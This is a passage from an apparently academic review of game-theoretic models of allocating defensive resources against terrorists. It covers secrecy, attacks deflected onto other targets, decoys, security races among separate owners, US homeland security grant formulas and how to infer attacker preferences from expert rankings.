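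The argument that a public defender can always copy a secret one assumes that the defender's beliefs about the attacker are sound. Nikoofal and Zhuang consider a terrorist whose valuations are well above or below what the government believes, so their result need not contradict that argument. If the plant were worth 7 to the attacker instead of 6, then under the public division of 0.55 and 0.25 an attack on the plant would be worth 5.25 and one on the monument 4.5. The attack would move to the plant, and the defender's expected loss would be 75.

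The defender could also reduce the harm without secrecy by publicly dividing the budget into 0.14 for the monument and 0.66 for the plant, which limits the expected loss to 34 wherever the attack falls. The result therefore supports spreading protection at least as much as hiding it. In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) also report earlier work in which the attacker's private information did not change the defender's preference for truthful disclosure.

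Models of secrecy differ in how much the attacker can work out. According to Zhuang and colleagues, a 2005 study of missile deployment assumed that the attacker did not know the defender's options, whereas most models assume only that the attacker does not know which option the defender chose. Secrecy looks better under the first assumption. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compares three cases in which an intruder already inside a computer network sees the protection exactly, learns how often the defender protects each part of the network, or sees nothing. The paper treats complete concealment as the defender's best case. In the running example, two of the features that favour publicity are that the attacker and defender value targets differently and that protection is divisible. The paper's model has neither feature, because its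 game is zero-sum and its defender protects whole points in the network.

### Publishing weaknesses

Governments must also decide whether to publish what they know about a target's weak points. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, surveyed 186 American homeland security officials. Of these, 67 per cent said the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000, and five officials said it had decreased. Shapiro and Siegel argue that governments this cautious overlook the protection that publicity can bring. Critical reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, helped overcome the nuclear industry's resistance to stricter security at power plants.

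The *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) models this by assuming that information about a site lowers the chance that an attack there succeeds. Publishing is more attractive when the attacker probably already knows about the weakness. In a second model, the government and the terrorists both search for vulnerable targets, and the government can fully protect any it finds. General information speeds up both searches. If it helps the government enough, the terrorists are better off not searching for more targets, though they may still attack one they already know about.

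In the first model, publication that drives the attacker to another site always helps, because the attacker and defender rank the sites in the same order. If they value the sites differently, a published report can cause harmful deflection just as a barrier can. Suppose a report on the monument's weaknesses leads its managers to fix them, lowering *p*₁ from 1 to 0.5. The attack then moves to the plant, and the expected loss rises from 40 to 100. The *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* treats identical valuations as the worst case for its later results, arguing that information worth releasing when valuations are identical is also worth releasing when they differ. The monument is an exception if the report must be published in full or not at all and the defender has no money to protect the plant.

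### Protection that cannot be divided

The case for publicizing defenses assumes that protection has diminishing returns and that the defender can divide it as finely as it likes. Air marshals do not fit these assumptions, because one marshal cannot be split between flights. Bier suggests that if there were enough marshals for every flight, carrying their weapons openly might deter attackers better than hiding their identity. When there are too few, the defender should conceal which flights they are on.

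Harmful deflection is more likely when the attacker can see this kind of protection, as with the guard who always stood at the monument. Moving the guard at random avoids this and also deters more attackers. Wherever a visible guard stands, the other target is worth at least 6, so only an attacker with a *K* of 6 or more stays away. With the best random policy, neither target is worth more than 3.75, so publishing the odds deters any attacker with a *K* of 3.75 or more.

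In *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues measure how much less effective resources are when the opponent can see them in advance. Two players compete over several sites, and whoever commits more resources to a site wins it. One player can place some resources in advance, where the opponent sees them, and keep others for a randomized, last-minute allocation. Against an opponent with one unit, that player needs either one last-minute unit or two visible units to win half the total value. To win a quarter, the player needs either 0.5 last-minute units or 1.33 visible ones. Paarporn and colleagues prove that last-minute resources are always at least twice as effective as visible ones.

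The result depends on the rule that the larger force always wins. Under that rule, an opponent that can see the other side's resources knows exactly how much it has to beat. If more protection only lowers the attacker's chances gradually, as in Bier's model, seeing the protection is much less useful to the attacker.

### Protection as a clue

An attacker who is unsure what a target is worth may take protection as evidence of its value. Suppose the attacker thinks the plant is equally likely to be worth 12 or nothing, so that its average value is still 6. If the defender protects such plants only when they are valuable, any protection shows the attacker that this one is worth 12. Lowering *p*₂ to 0.9 would then make an attack on the plant worth 10.8 to the attacker, more than an attack on the unprotected monument. The attacker would switch to the plant, and the expected loss would rise from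 40 to 90. The defender would have to bring *p*₂ below 0.83 to send the attacker back to the monument, and any smaller reduction would be worse than no protection.

If an attacker reads protection as a sign of value, harmful deflection becomes more likely when the defender protects something valuable that the attacker has overlooked. It becomes less likely when the defender protects the monument, because the attacker is slower to abandon it.

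Extra protection at a weak site reduces the damage from an attack, but may also invite one by revealing the weakness. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers this trade-off when the defender knows how vulnerable a site is and the attacker does not. If weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, the defender generally does best to allocate its resources the same way however vulnerable the site is, so that the attacker learns nothing. If an additional unit of protection does more good at a weak site, protecting it may be worth the risk of revealing the weakness.

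In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) let the defender reveal its allocation truthfully, lie about it or say nothing. Zhuang and colleagues extend this approach to repeated encounters with an attacker who is unsure what type of defender it faces. Some defenders prefer secrecy or deception even when telling the truth costs less, because they can pass as a type that attackers are less interested in. The deception lasts only one period if the attacker then learns what the defences were, but can last longer otherwise. The attacker in this model only decides whether to attack, so the defender benefits from deterrence and not from moving the attack to another target.

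A defender could also mislead attackers by guarding things of little value. Bier mentions this possibility and cites *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006), although in that paper's model the attacker misleads and the defender has to guess. The paper's main example is the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944. The Allies assembled inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft near Dover to suggest a landing at Calais, and nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the real landing.

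The model suggests that such tricks cannot be routine. If the opponent can easily see where most of the resources are and the attacker always uses a large feint, the opponent learns to expect the real attack at the other place. The attacker therefore has to randomize, sometimes putting everything into the real target and sometimes putting more than half into the feint. By analogy, a defender who always guarded worthless sites most heavily would teach attackers to look for lightly guarded sites.

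*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) studies this kind of inference in more detail. An attacker moves through a network towards several assets, only one of which is the real target, and watches where the defender sends resources to guess which it is. The defender has to build up protection at the real target without giving it away. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) proves that, in a setting where a defender can signal by visibly wasting money, committing to a signalling rule in advance makes the defender strictly better off. Public protection in the running example likewise helped because the defender had made a commitment it could not secretly abandon.

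### Decoys

Computer defenders often set up "honeypots", fake machines that appear to hold valuable information. Bier notes that they exploit the attacker's uncertainty about what each machine holds. Honeypots work only while the attacker cannot tell them from real machines. In *Concealing Cyber-Decoys using Two-Sided Feature Deception Games*, the defender can spend resources to make the decoys look more real or the real machines look more like decoys. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) calculates how many honeypots a network should have when they cost money to maintain and the attacker judges each machine by the signals it gives off.

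A decoy of the attacker's preferred target can deflect an attack to a more damaging one, just as protection can. If the defender built a perfect copy of the monument, the attacker would have only an even chance of striking the real one. Attacking a monument would then be worth 5 to the attacker, compared with 6 for the plant, so the attacker would switch to the plant and the expected loss would rise from 40 to 100. A decoy of the plant, which the defender most wants to protect, makes this switch less likely. It lowers the worth of attacking a plant from 6 to 3, so the defender can safely reduce *p*₁ at the monument to just above 0.3 instead of 0.6.

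Using a decoy that the attacker finds more attractive than any real target is safer still, because an attack on the decoy does the defender little harm. The protection lasts only until the attacker recognises the decoy, after which the real targets are as exposed as before.

### Attackers drawn to defended targets

Bier gives the Pentagon as an example of a target whose defences might increase the publicity an attacker gains from hitting it. Protection still makes such a target less attractive if it lowers *p* by a larger factor than it raises *a*.

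Even then, deterrence takes more protection. Suppose a target's value to the attacker rises in proportion to 1/√*p*, so that dividing the success probability by four doubles the value. An attack on the monument is worth 10 × √*p*₁, and one on the plant 6 × √*p*₂. To deter an attacker with a *K* of 5, the defender must lower *p*₁ to 0.25 and *p*₂ to 0.69, which takes about 1.06 units of protection instead of 0.67.

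As in the earlier example of an attacker who seeks prestige, protecting the monument is less likely to cause harmful deflection, but protecting the plant may draw the attack there if protection attracts the attacker strongly enough. With the plant unprotected, the attacker now switches to it when *p*₁ falls below 0.36 instead of 0.6, and the expected loss just before the switch is 14.4 instead of 24. A defender facing such attackers has a reason to hide the plant's protection even when it would publish the monument's, since an attacker gains little prestige from beating defences that nobody knew about.

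## Targets protected by separate owners or agencies

A single defender stops adding protection to the monument before the attack shifts, because a loss at the chemical plant counts as much as any other. If the two targets have separate owners, the monument's owner has no such reason to stop. With *p*₁ just above 0.6, that owner expects to lose 24. A little more protection shifts the attack to the unprotected plant, so the monument's owner avoids that loss, the plant's owner loses 100, and the total loss rises by 76. This can happen even if both owners know the attacker's values exactly, and the monument's owner can use that knowledge to work out how little extra protection is enough.

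The plant's owner can shift the attack back to the monument by adding protection too. Suppose, as before, that each tenth of a unit of protection costs 2. Whichever owner expects the attack can divert it by adding a little more protection, so neither has a reason to stop until both targets are perfectly safe. Each owner ends up spending 20, because even an owner certain of being attacked would rather pay 20 than lose 40 or 100. Together they spend 40, whereas a single defender would spend 8 on the monument and accept an expected loss of 24 there, for a total of 32.

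*Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* reaches a similar result for defenders who each guard their own targets against an attacker who strikes the least protected one. The defenders may never reach an equilibrium, where none of them wants to change its choices. If they do, each fully protects all of its own targets, which is generally more protection than the best joint plan requires.

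### Governments that push attacks onto each other

The idea goes back to *The calculus of dissent* (Sandler and Lapan, 1988), which models a terrorist group that decides whether to attack and which of two targets to strike, while each target chooses its own protection. Sandler and Lapan find that targets tend to protect themselves too much against domestic terrorism, but can protect themselves too much or too little against transnational terrorism. A government might do too little, for instance, if an attack on its soil would mostly harm foreigners.

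Sandler and Lapan also find that better information about the terrorists' preferences can make uncoordinated defence more wasteful, and that perfect information may leave no equilibrium. To see how this could happen in the running example, suppose that lowering a target's success probability from 1 to *p* costs −10 times the natural logarithm of *p*, so that perfect safety is unaffordable. Each owner adds protection to divert the attack to the other, until the monument's owner would have to bring *p*₁ below about 0.09 to escape it. At that point it is cheaper for the monument's owner to cut protection until *p*₁ is 0.25 and accept the attack. The plant's owner can then cut protection too, until *p*₂ is just under 0.42. But a trivial amount of extra protection at the monument would then move the attack to the plant, so the owners start adding protection again.

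Mathews and Lowenberg describe the result as a "deterrence race" and compare it to the overuse of a common resource. Each country gains by acting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted.

### The security race

Uncertainty about the attacker removes the sudden switch but not the incentive to push the attack elsewhere. Take two identical targets with separate owners. A successful attack costs the owner 100, the attacker chooses target 1 with probability *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂), and protection again costs −10 ln *p*. The first owner minimises

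100 × *p*₁ × *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) − 10 ln *p*₁.

1. Setting the derivative with respect to *p*₁ to zero, and then setting both probabilities equal to *p*, gives 75 = 10/*p*. Each owner therefore chooses a *p* of about 0.13.
2. A joint planner minimises the two owners' combined costs, which are 100*p* − 20 ln *p* when both targets have the same protection. The derivative is zero when 100 = 20/*p*, so the planner chooses 0.20.

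| | Success probability at each target | Expected loss from attack | Cost of protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 0.13 | 13.3 | 40.3 | 53.6 |
| Joint planner | 0.20 | 20.0 | 32.2 | 52.2 |

If both owners start from the planner's choice, either can gain by lowering its own *p*. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0.19 costs an owner 0.51 and reduces that owner's expected loss by 0.74. But the neighbour's expected loss rises by 0.26, so the two together save only 0.48, less than the protection costs. If the owners take turns responding to each other, the first lowers its *p* to 0.15, the second lowers its own to 0.137, the first then moves to 0.134, and both end up at about 0.133.

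Bier calls this a "security race" and warns against counting the lower success probabilities in its favour. Attacks succeed less often under separate ownership, but the owners spend more on that protection than it is worth to them jointly. This can happen even if the owners wish each other no harm, as long as each cares much less about the other's losses than about its own. Bier suggests that the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express when it made the mail more secure, and that aviation security may have shifted risk to other kinds of transport. Mathews and Lowenberg cite laboratory experiments by Cadigan and Schmitt (2010) confirming that people in this position overinvest.

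With two owners, the waste is under 3 per cent of the total, but Bier finds that it can grow without limit as the number of owners rises. Suppose each target's value to the attacker is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, independently of the others. Each owner then chooses a *p* of 0.1 and spends 23 on protection, however many owners there are, because two effects cancel exactly. With more targets, each is less likely to be the attacker's favourite, but the attacker's top choices are also closer in value, so a little extra protection is more likely to send the attack elsewhere.

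| Number of targets | Total cost, separate owners | Total cost, joint planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 52 |
| 10 | 240 | 100 |
| 100 | 2,313 | 100 |

The planner protects nothing once there are ten targets. The waste does not always grow like this. If each target's chance of attack is its *p* divided by the sum of all the *p*s, as in the earlier formula, separate owners also stop buying protection once there are 20 of them. The outcome depends largely on how readily the attacker switches when there are many similar alternatives.

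Bier applies the point to public spending on buildings, using a hypothetical technology that makes a building invulnerable but is affordable only for towers of more than 100 storeys. If attackers moved to towers of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings would benefit but society would hardly be safer. Those owners might still lobby the government to pay for the technology. Public money would make more sense if attackers cared only about a few famous buildings and would not switch to others.

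### When one owner's protection helps the others

Some protection also benefits other owners. A company that keeps viruses off its own computers, for example, stops them spreading from there to other people's. Bier notes that owners in this situation tend to buy too little protection and rely on each other's.

Suppose the two owners share a computer network, and an intruder has to get past both owners' defences to damage either one. An attack then succeeds with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂, and falls on each owner half the time. With the same losses and costs as before, separate owners stop buying protection when *p*₁ × *p*₂ falls to 0.2, while a joint planner would continue to 0.1. The total cost is 36 for the separate owners and 33 for the planner. It is also unclear who will pay, because one owner could buy all the protection while the other buys none, and neither would gain by changing how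 much it buys.

Both effects can occur in the same system. In *Attack and Interception in Networks*, Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta (2021) study an attacker who carries a bomb or contraband through a network of cities, each of which may intercept it. A city that intercepts more protects those further along the route but makes itself a less attractive target. Suppose two cities on one route are worth 0.6 and 0.8 to the attacker, and intercepting with probability *x* costs a city *x*²/2. In their model, the first city intercepts about 32 per cent of the time if each city acts only in its own interest. If the cities defend jointly, it intercepts 60 per cent of the time, and the attacker's expected gain falls from 0.41 to 0.24.

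Retaliation by one country can also benefit others, because it raises the attacker's outside option *K* everywhere. Lee and Sandler (1989), in *On the optimal retaliation against terrorists*, argue that the problem is worse than the usual concern about free riding suggests, because a country may be able to sell the terrorists some relief from retaliation rather than merely contribute nothing. They call this the "paid-rider option".

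### Central control, insurance and agreements

Putting one defender in charge of every target removes the incentive to push attacks onto others. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson find that a central allocation is better for the defenders as a group, though not necessarily for each of them. Under the best central division of 0.8 units, the monument's owner bears the whole expected loss of 18, and would avoid it with slightly more protection. Bloch and colleagues find that central defence of their networks may also leave the defender of the first target on a route worse off, and that defender may need a subsidy before joining.

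Central protection can also change what other people do. Bier reports that Keohane and Zeckhauser, in *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (2003), show that as a government makes New York safer, more people may go there, which makes the city a more attractive target. Under certain conditions, this cancels the benefit of the protection entirely. Bier considers the assumptions idealised but thinks a weaker version of the effect could still reduce the value of public protection.

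Insurance can reduce people's incentive to take precautions, which is usually seen as a drawback. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, argue that this can be an advantage when precautions push terrorists towards less protected targets, and that it gives governments a reason to subsidise terrorism insurance. They suggest that such effects may also explain why governments reacted more strongly to shortages of terrorism insurance than of other catastrophe insurance.

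In the symmetric example, if insurance covers a third of the loss and the premium does not depend on the owner's own protection, each owner has 67 at stake instead of 100 and chooses the planner's *p* of 0.20. With full insurance, the owners buy no protection, and the expected loss rises to 100. If the insurer sets each owner's premium according to that owner's risk alone, owners again have an incentive to shift the attack elsewhere. Bier expects insurers to do better than this, because an insurer that covers many buildings bears part of the loss wherever the attack goes and so has less reason to reward protection that only moves the attack.

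Partial insurance does little to stop an owner from diverting the attack when the attacker's values are known. If a policy covered 90 per cent of the loss at the monument, its owner would still save 2.4 by moving the attack to the plant, and the last bit of protection needed to pass the threshold costs almost nothing. Insurance also makes matters worse where owners already protect too little. On the shared network, covering a third of each loss would raise the chance of a successful attack from 0.2 to 0.3, although the planner would want it to be 0.1.

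The owners could also agree that the plant's owner will pay the monument's owner to keep *p*₁ just above 0.6. Any payment between 24 and 100 would leave both better off than if the attack moved to the plant. The plant's owner would need to be able to check that the monument has no hidden protection. With several plants, each owner might wait for another to pay. Such payments would also reward anyone who could credibly threaten to push an attack onto a neighbour. Bier cites work by Arce and Sandler showing that binding treaties between countries may solve the free-rider problem, but a government that can profit by selling out has a reason to stay outside the treaty.

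The law could instead make owners pay for attacks that they deflect onto others. In *Optimal Liability for Terrorism*, Lakdawalla and Talley show that some set of liability rules would give targets' owners the right incentives, but that such rules would often require unlikely defendants to pay unlikely plaintiffs. After an attack on the plant, for example, the monument's owner might owe damages for guarding the monument so heavily that the attacker chose the plant. Lakdawalla and Talley doubt that existing law could easily accommodate such rules.

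### Politics and the American grant formula

A central government may act like several defenders rather than one. Bier points out that a federal agency may count only the costs and benefits in its own field, such as aviation, and ignore the risk it moves to others. Legislators who divide a common budget may likewise each seek protection for their own district, since a member of Congress from Wyoming, for example, gains nothing by admitting that the state is an unlikely target.

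American homeland security grants are the standard example. The grants at first guaranteed each state at least 0.75 per cent of the total, regardless of its size, risk or need, and according to Bier this minimum took up 40 per cent of the money. The U.S. Code records this minimum, along with one of 0.25 per cent for each of four island territories. Some states then distributed their own share in the same way. California gave every county a base amount of $5,000, and an official in a rural county in Washington state complained of receiving equipment that Seattle needed more. A separate programme for the cities at highest risk grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year.

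Such guarantees may have a political use. Bier cites Zycher's argument that some "efficient" pork-barrel spending buys the votes needed for more urgent spending. But Brunet found that the 0.75 per cent minimum was higher than most minimums in other federal grant programmes, which suggests that Congress could have bought the votes for less.

Congress changed the formula in 2007. Under the U.S. Code's *State Homeland Security Grant Program*, each state's minimum share fell in steps from 0.375 per cent in 2008 to 0.35 per cent from 2012 onwards. The island territories each get at least 0.08 per cent. The reduction is smaller than it looks, because the percentage now applies to the combined funding of the state and city programmes, while the minimum is paid from the state programme alone.

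*Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's notice to applicants, lists a minimum allocation of $4,362,750, or about 1.1 per cent of the $394.25 million state programme. Of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, 38 receive exactly that amount. Together, the guaranteed minimums take up about 59 per cent of the state programme, more than the 40 per cent that Bier criticised.

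| | State programme | City programme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $394.3 million | $584.3 million | $978.5 million |
| Guaranteed minimums | $230.9 million | none | $230.9 million |
| New York State | $59.2 million | $142.5 million | $201.7 million |
| Wyoming | $4.4 million | none | $4.4 million |

The allocation looks better when the two programmes are taken together, because less than a quarter of the money goes on guaranteed minimums and DHS distributes the rest according to its own assessment of risk. Wyoming, with roughly 590,000 people, still receives about $7 per head from the state programme, while New York, with about 20 million, receives about $3. The city programme raises New York's total to about $10 per head, so the old complaint about Wyoming now applies only to the state grants.

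Because the guaranteed money goes mostly to unlikely targets, it causes little harmful deflection. A larger distortion could come from the executive branch, which controls the money above the minimum. In 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that runs the grants, decided to give only the legal minimum to "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Courthouse News reported that a FEMA memo recommended giving the rest to jurisdictions that complied. AP's *Federal judge says Trump administration must restore disaster money to Democratic states* put the reductions at more than $233 million across the District of Columbia and eight states, including New York.

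This is a poor way to move money for a defender worried about deflection. It lowers protection in New York, where an attack could do great damage, for reasons unrelated to what attackers want or what the country would lose. The minimum that critics had called wasteful also limited how much FEMA could cut.

A federal judge ruled in December 2025 that the reallocation broke the law on how agencies make decisions, as Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Unlawfully Froze Funds for Sanctuary States, Judge Says* (2025) reported. The government dropped its appeal, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Protects Critical Homeland Security Funding from Politically Motivated Cut* (2026).

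Under new conditions on the 2026 grants, DHS withholds 20 per cent of each award until the recipient proves that it meets election security requirements, and states must spend at least 10 per cent of their state-programme money on border crisis response and immigration enforcement. In July 2026, 25 states sued over conditions of this kind (CBS News, *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding*, 2026). Four local governments sued separately over the election requirements in August (Teale, *Counties and cities sue over counterterrorism grant rule changes*, 2026).

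## Estimating what attackers value, and the cost of getting it wrong

Anyone who divides a protection budget, whether a central government or a single owner, needs to estimate what attackers want. In the running example, the harm from an error in that estimate depends more on the error's direction than on its size.

Suppose the defender has 0.8 units and knows that the attacker values the chemical plant at 6, but misjudges how much the attacker values the monument, which is 10. The defender then applies Powell's rule with the wrong value for the monument.

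| Defender's estimate of the monument's value | Spent on the monument, plant | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.14, 0.66 | monument | 34 |
| 5 | 0.35, 0.45 | monument | 26 |
| 9 | 0.52, 0.28 | monument | 19 |
| 10 (correct) | 0.55, 0.25 | monument, by the tie rule | 18 |
| 10.1 | 0.553, 0.247 | plant | 75 |
| 11 | 0.58, 0.22 | plant | 78 |
| 20 | 0.72, 0.08 | plant | 92 |

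The first row represents a defender who assumes that the attacker shares its valuations, since the ratio of 2.4 to 6 is the same as the ratio of 40 to 100. That assumption is badly wrong, yet it adds only 16 to the expected loss, while an estimate that is 1 per cent too high adds 57.

At the correct division, an attack on either target is worth 4.5 to the attacker. A defender who overestimates the monument's appeal moves protection there from the plant, and even a tiny move makes the plant the better target. If the defender underestimates it and moves protection to the plant instead, the attack stays at the monument, and the loss rises only because the monument is a little less safe. The worst possible underestimate puts all the protection at the plant and leads to a loss of 40, while the worst overestimate leads to a loss of 100.

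Only the ratio of the two values matters here, so underestimating the plant's value is as dangerous as overestimating the monument's, and overestimating both by 10 per cent does no harm. In general, overestimating how much the attacker values the target with the lower *d*/*a* is the error to avoid, because it shifts the attack towards the target with the higher *d*/*a*.

A small safety margin adds little to the expected loss. If the defender sets *p*₁ at 0.46 and *p*₂ at 0.74, the expected loss is 18.4, and the attack stays at the monument as long as its true value is above about 9.65. That covers an error of only 3 or 4 per cent, and any estimate of a terrorist's preferences can be expected to be less accurate than that. If the defender's estimate of the ratio is right on average but typically off by 10 per cent, the defender should plan as if the monument were worth about 7.9, which gives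 an expected loss of about 21. Planning on the best estimate of 10 would give an expected loss of about 46, because half the time the attack would go to the plant.

When the defender is trying to deter the attack altogether, underestimating either target's value to the attacker becomes the dangerous error, because it can leave an attack worthwhile. Overestimating only wastes protection. Suppose the attacker's outside option *K* is 5, and the defender uses about 0.67 units to reduce the estimated value of attacking each target to 5. If the monument is really worth 11 to the attacker, attacking it is worth 5.5, so the attack goes ahead with an expected loss of 20. If the plant is really worth 6.5, the attacker strikes the plant and the expected loss is 83.

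### Choosing a measure of attractiveness

Estimates of attacker value often start from something officials can count. Bier, Haphuriwat and colleagues (2008), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Defense of Targets Based on Differing Measures*, compared four such measures: expected property damage, expected deaths, and two measures of infrastructure (airports and bridges). They also found that the best allocation depended heavily on cost effectiveness, meaning how much safety each dollar buys.

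How the defender should divide a budget among the ten urban areas in Wang and Bier's data depends heavily on how much protection each dollar buys. Suppose the defender has $100 million and knows that the attacker chooses targets by expected property loss. If each million dollars spent on a city cuts an attack's chance of success there by about 1 per cent, Powell's rule gives all the money to New York, because even spending all of it there would not make New York less attractive than an unprotected Chicago. At 2 per cent, Chicago gets 18 per cent of the money. At 10 per cent, the defender funds seven cities and New York's share falls to 35 per cent. A debate about whether New York gets too much may therefore be a disagreement about how well protection works.

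The next table keeps the 2 per cent figure and changes the attacker's measure. Percentages may not add to 100 because of rounding.

| Attacker chooses by | New York | Chicago | Los Angeles | Boston | Newark | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property loss | 82% | 18% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Population | 33% | 27% | 34% | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Air departures | 16% | 42% | 26% | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| Bridge traffic | 32% | 1% | 4% | 38% | 25% | 0 |

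Protection based on a wrong guess about the attacker's measure can lead to larger losses than no protection. Suppose the defender's losses are the property losses, and the defender adopts one of these four plans without knowing which measure the attacker uses. The expected losses, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Defender's plan assumes | Attacker uses property loss | Attacker uses population | Attacker uses air departures | Attacker uses bridge traffic |
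|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No protection) | 413 | 34 | 115 | 18 |
| Property loss | 80 | 34 | 34 | 18 |
| Population | 212 | 17 | 66 | 18 |
| Air departures | 300 | 300 | 9 | 18 |
| Bridge traffic | 217 | 32 | 113 | 4 |

The plan for air departures leads to the largest loss when its assumption about the attacker is wrong. It protects Los Angeles more heavily than New York, so an attacker who cares about population moves from Los Angeles to New York, and the loss rises from $34 million to $300 million. The plan based on the defender's own losses never leads to a loss above $80 million. A correct guess gives the lowest loss in every column, but some of those losses are low only if the attacker breaks a tie in the defender's favour. Under the population plan, five cities are equally attractive to an attacker who cares about population, and the loss is $17 million if that attacker picks Los Angeles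 but $212 million if it picks New York.

These calculations let the attacker and defender use different measures. Nikoofal and Gümüs write in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation* that in the 2008 model, the attacker's value for each target varies at random around the defender's. Changing the measure in that model changes both sides' valuations together, so the model may understate the harm from misjudging the attacker's.

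### Inferring weights from rankings

An attacker probably cares about several things, so the defender has to estimate how much weight the attacker gives each one. Intelligence analysts know a lot about terrorist groups, but few are used to putting numbers on preferences. Wang and Bier therefore ask experts only to rank some of the targets, and infer the weights from the rankings.

1. The analyst lists the attributes of a target that might matter to the attacker and scores every target on each, from 0 for the least attractive to 1 for the most. The scores are logarithmic, so doubling the property loss always adds the same amount. Chicago's expected property loss is 28 per cent of New York's, but its score is 0.69.
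2. The analyst adds the unobserved attribute described earlier, which covers whatever the defender has missed. Nobody knows how the targets score on it, so each score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.
3. A target's value to the attacker is the weighted sum of its scores. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1.
4. Each expert gives a partial ranking, such as the five most attractive targets and the least attractive.
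5. A computer draws many random combinations of weights and hidden scores, and works out the ranking that each implies. With one expert, it keeps the combinations that reproduce that expert's ranking. With several, it makes some combinations count for more than others, until each target comes out at each rank as often as the experts put it there. It changes the starting distribution as little as it can. Statisticians call this probabilistic inversion.
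6. The defender uses the resulting distribution of attacker values to find the division of protection with the lowest expected loss.

Rankings can also prevent a mistake that people make when they state weights directly. In Wang's example, an expert might say that population density matters a great deal to terrorists without realising that Jersey City is much denser than New York, and that a heavy weight on density would therefore make Jersey City a leading target. The same expert would be unlikely to rank Jersey City near the top.

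Wang and Bier tried the method on the ten urban areas with two invented experts. Expert 1 ranks New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington as the top five, in that order, and Houston last. Expert 2 ranks Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Houston and Boston as the top five, and Philadelphia last. Wang and Bier first used only property loss and population, then added air departures and the traffic on each area's busiest bridge.

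| | Weight on the unobserved attribute, two attributes | Weight on the unobserved attribute, four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 31% | 24% |
| Expert 2 | 40% | 18% |

The data explain most of this. New York exceeds Chicago in both property loss and population, so weights on those two attributes alone could not put Chicago first, as Expert 2 does. Chicago has the most air departures, however, so enough weight on that attribute can. Philadelphia exceeds Newark and Seattle in property loss, population and air departures, but it has the least bridge traffic of the ten cities, so a heavy weight on bridges can put it last. But Expert 1 ranks Houston last even though Houston exceeds Seattle on all four attributes, and only the unobserved attribute can explain that.

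The added attributes also changed how the money was divided among the cities. With two attributes, the best allocation for Expert 1 gave Washington more than San Francisco, although Expert 1 ranks San Francisco higher and the defender's concern in this case is expected property loss, which is larger in San Francisco. With four attributes, San Francisco got more than Washington. For Expert 2, the two-attribute allocation gave Houston only modest funding and Philadelphia a relatively large amount because of its population. Adding the transport data brought the allocation closer to Expert 2's ranking.

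### What the unobserved weight measures

The weight on the unobserved attribute measures how badly the listed attributes reproduce an expert's ranking, not the probability that the attacker has a hidden motive. If the expert overlooks the same motive as the defender, the listed attributes will fit the ranking well and the weight will be low, even if that motive matters greatly to the attacker.

Part of the unobserved attribute's weight comes from the method itself. In Wang's dissertation, the starting distribution treats all combinations of weights as equally likely, so each attribute begins with the same average weight. The unobserved attribute therefore starts at a third when there are two listed attributes and at a fifth when there are four. If Wang and Bier's case study began in the same way, going from two listed attributes to four would have lowered the average from 33 to 20 per cent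 before any rankings were used. Expert 1's figure fell by less, from 31 to 24 per cent, so the drop is not evidence that transport matters to Expert 1. Expert 2's fell by much more, which is better evidence that the transport data helped.

The number of targets also affects the estimate. Wang shows that even when an expert's ranking follows a listed attribute exactly, the unobserved attribute still gets some weight, because a short ranking could match the listed one by coincidence. Wang's rule of thumb is that this weight is negligible with 15 or more targets. The case study has ten, and its experts rank only six of them.

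A high weight on the unobserved attribute may also mean that the analyst assumed attackers want more of a known attribute when they actually want less. In another of Wang's hypothetical cases, five experts put Las Vegas in the top ten although it scores low on both property loss and population density. If weights cannot be negative, only the unobserved attribute can account for this ranking. If they can be negative, the estimated weights imply that the attacker prefers less crowded places, perhaps to do economic damage without killing many people.

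Wang suggests using the hidden scores to look for missing attributes. In one case, the scores were high for Los Angeles and low for Seattle and Jersey City, and Wang proposes the entertainment industry as a possible explanation. The analyst could add that attribute and see whether the unobserved weight falls. But Los Angeles differs from Seattle in many ways, and an analyst who tries enough attributes will find one that fits, whether or not any attacker cares about it. A better test would be whether the new attribute also improves the fit for experts whose rankings did not suggest it.

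Probabilistic inversion can also misrepresent disagreement among experts, because it uses only how often they put each target at each rank, not which judgments came from the same expert. In one of Wang's examples, some experts think population density matters a lot to the attacker and others think it matters less, but probabilistic inversion gives most of the probability to weights in between. An alternative, Bayesian density estimation, infers a separate distribution from each expert's ranking and averages them, so the result has two peaks, one for each group of experts.

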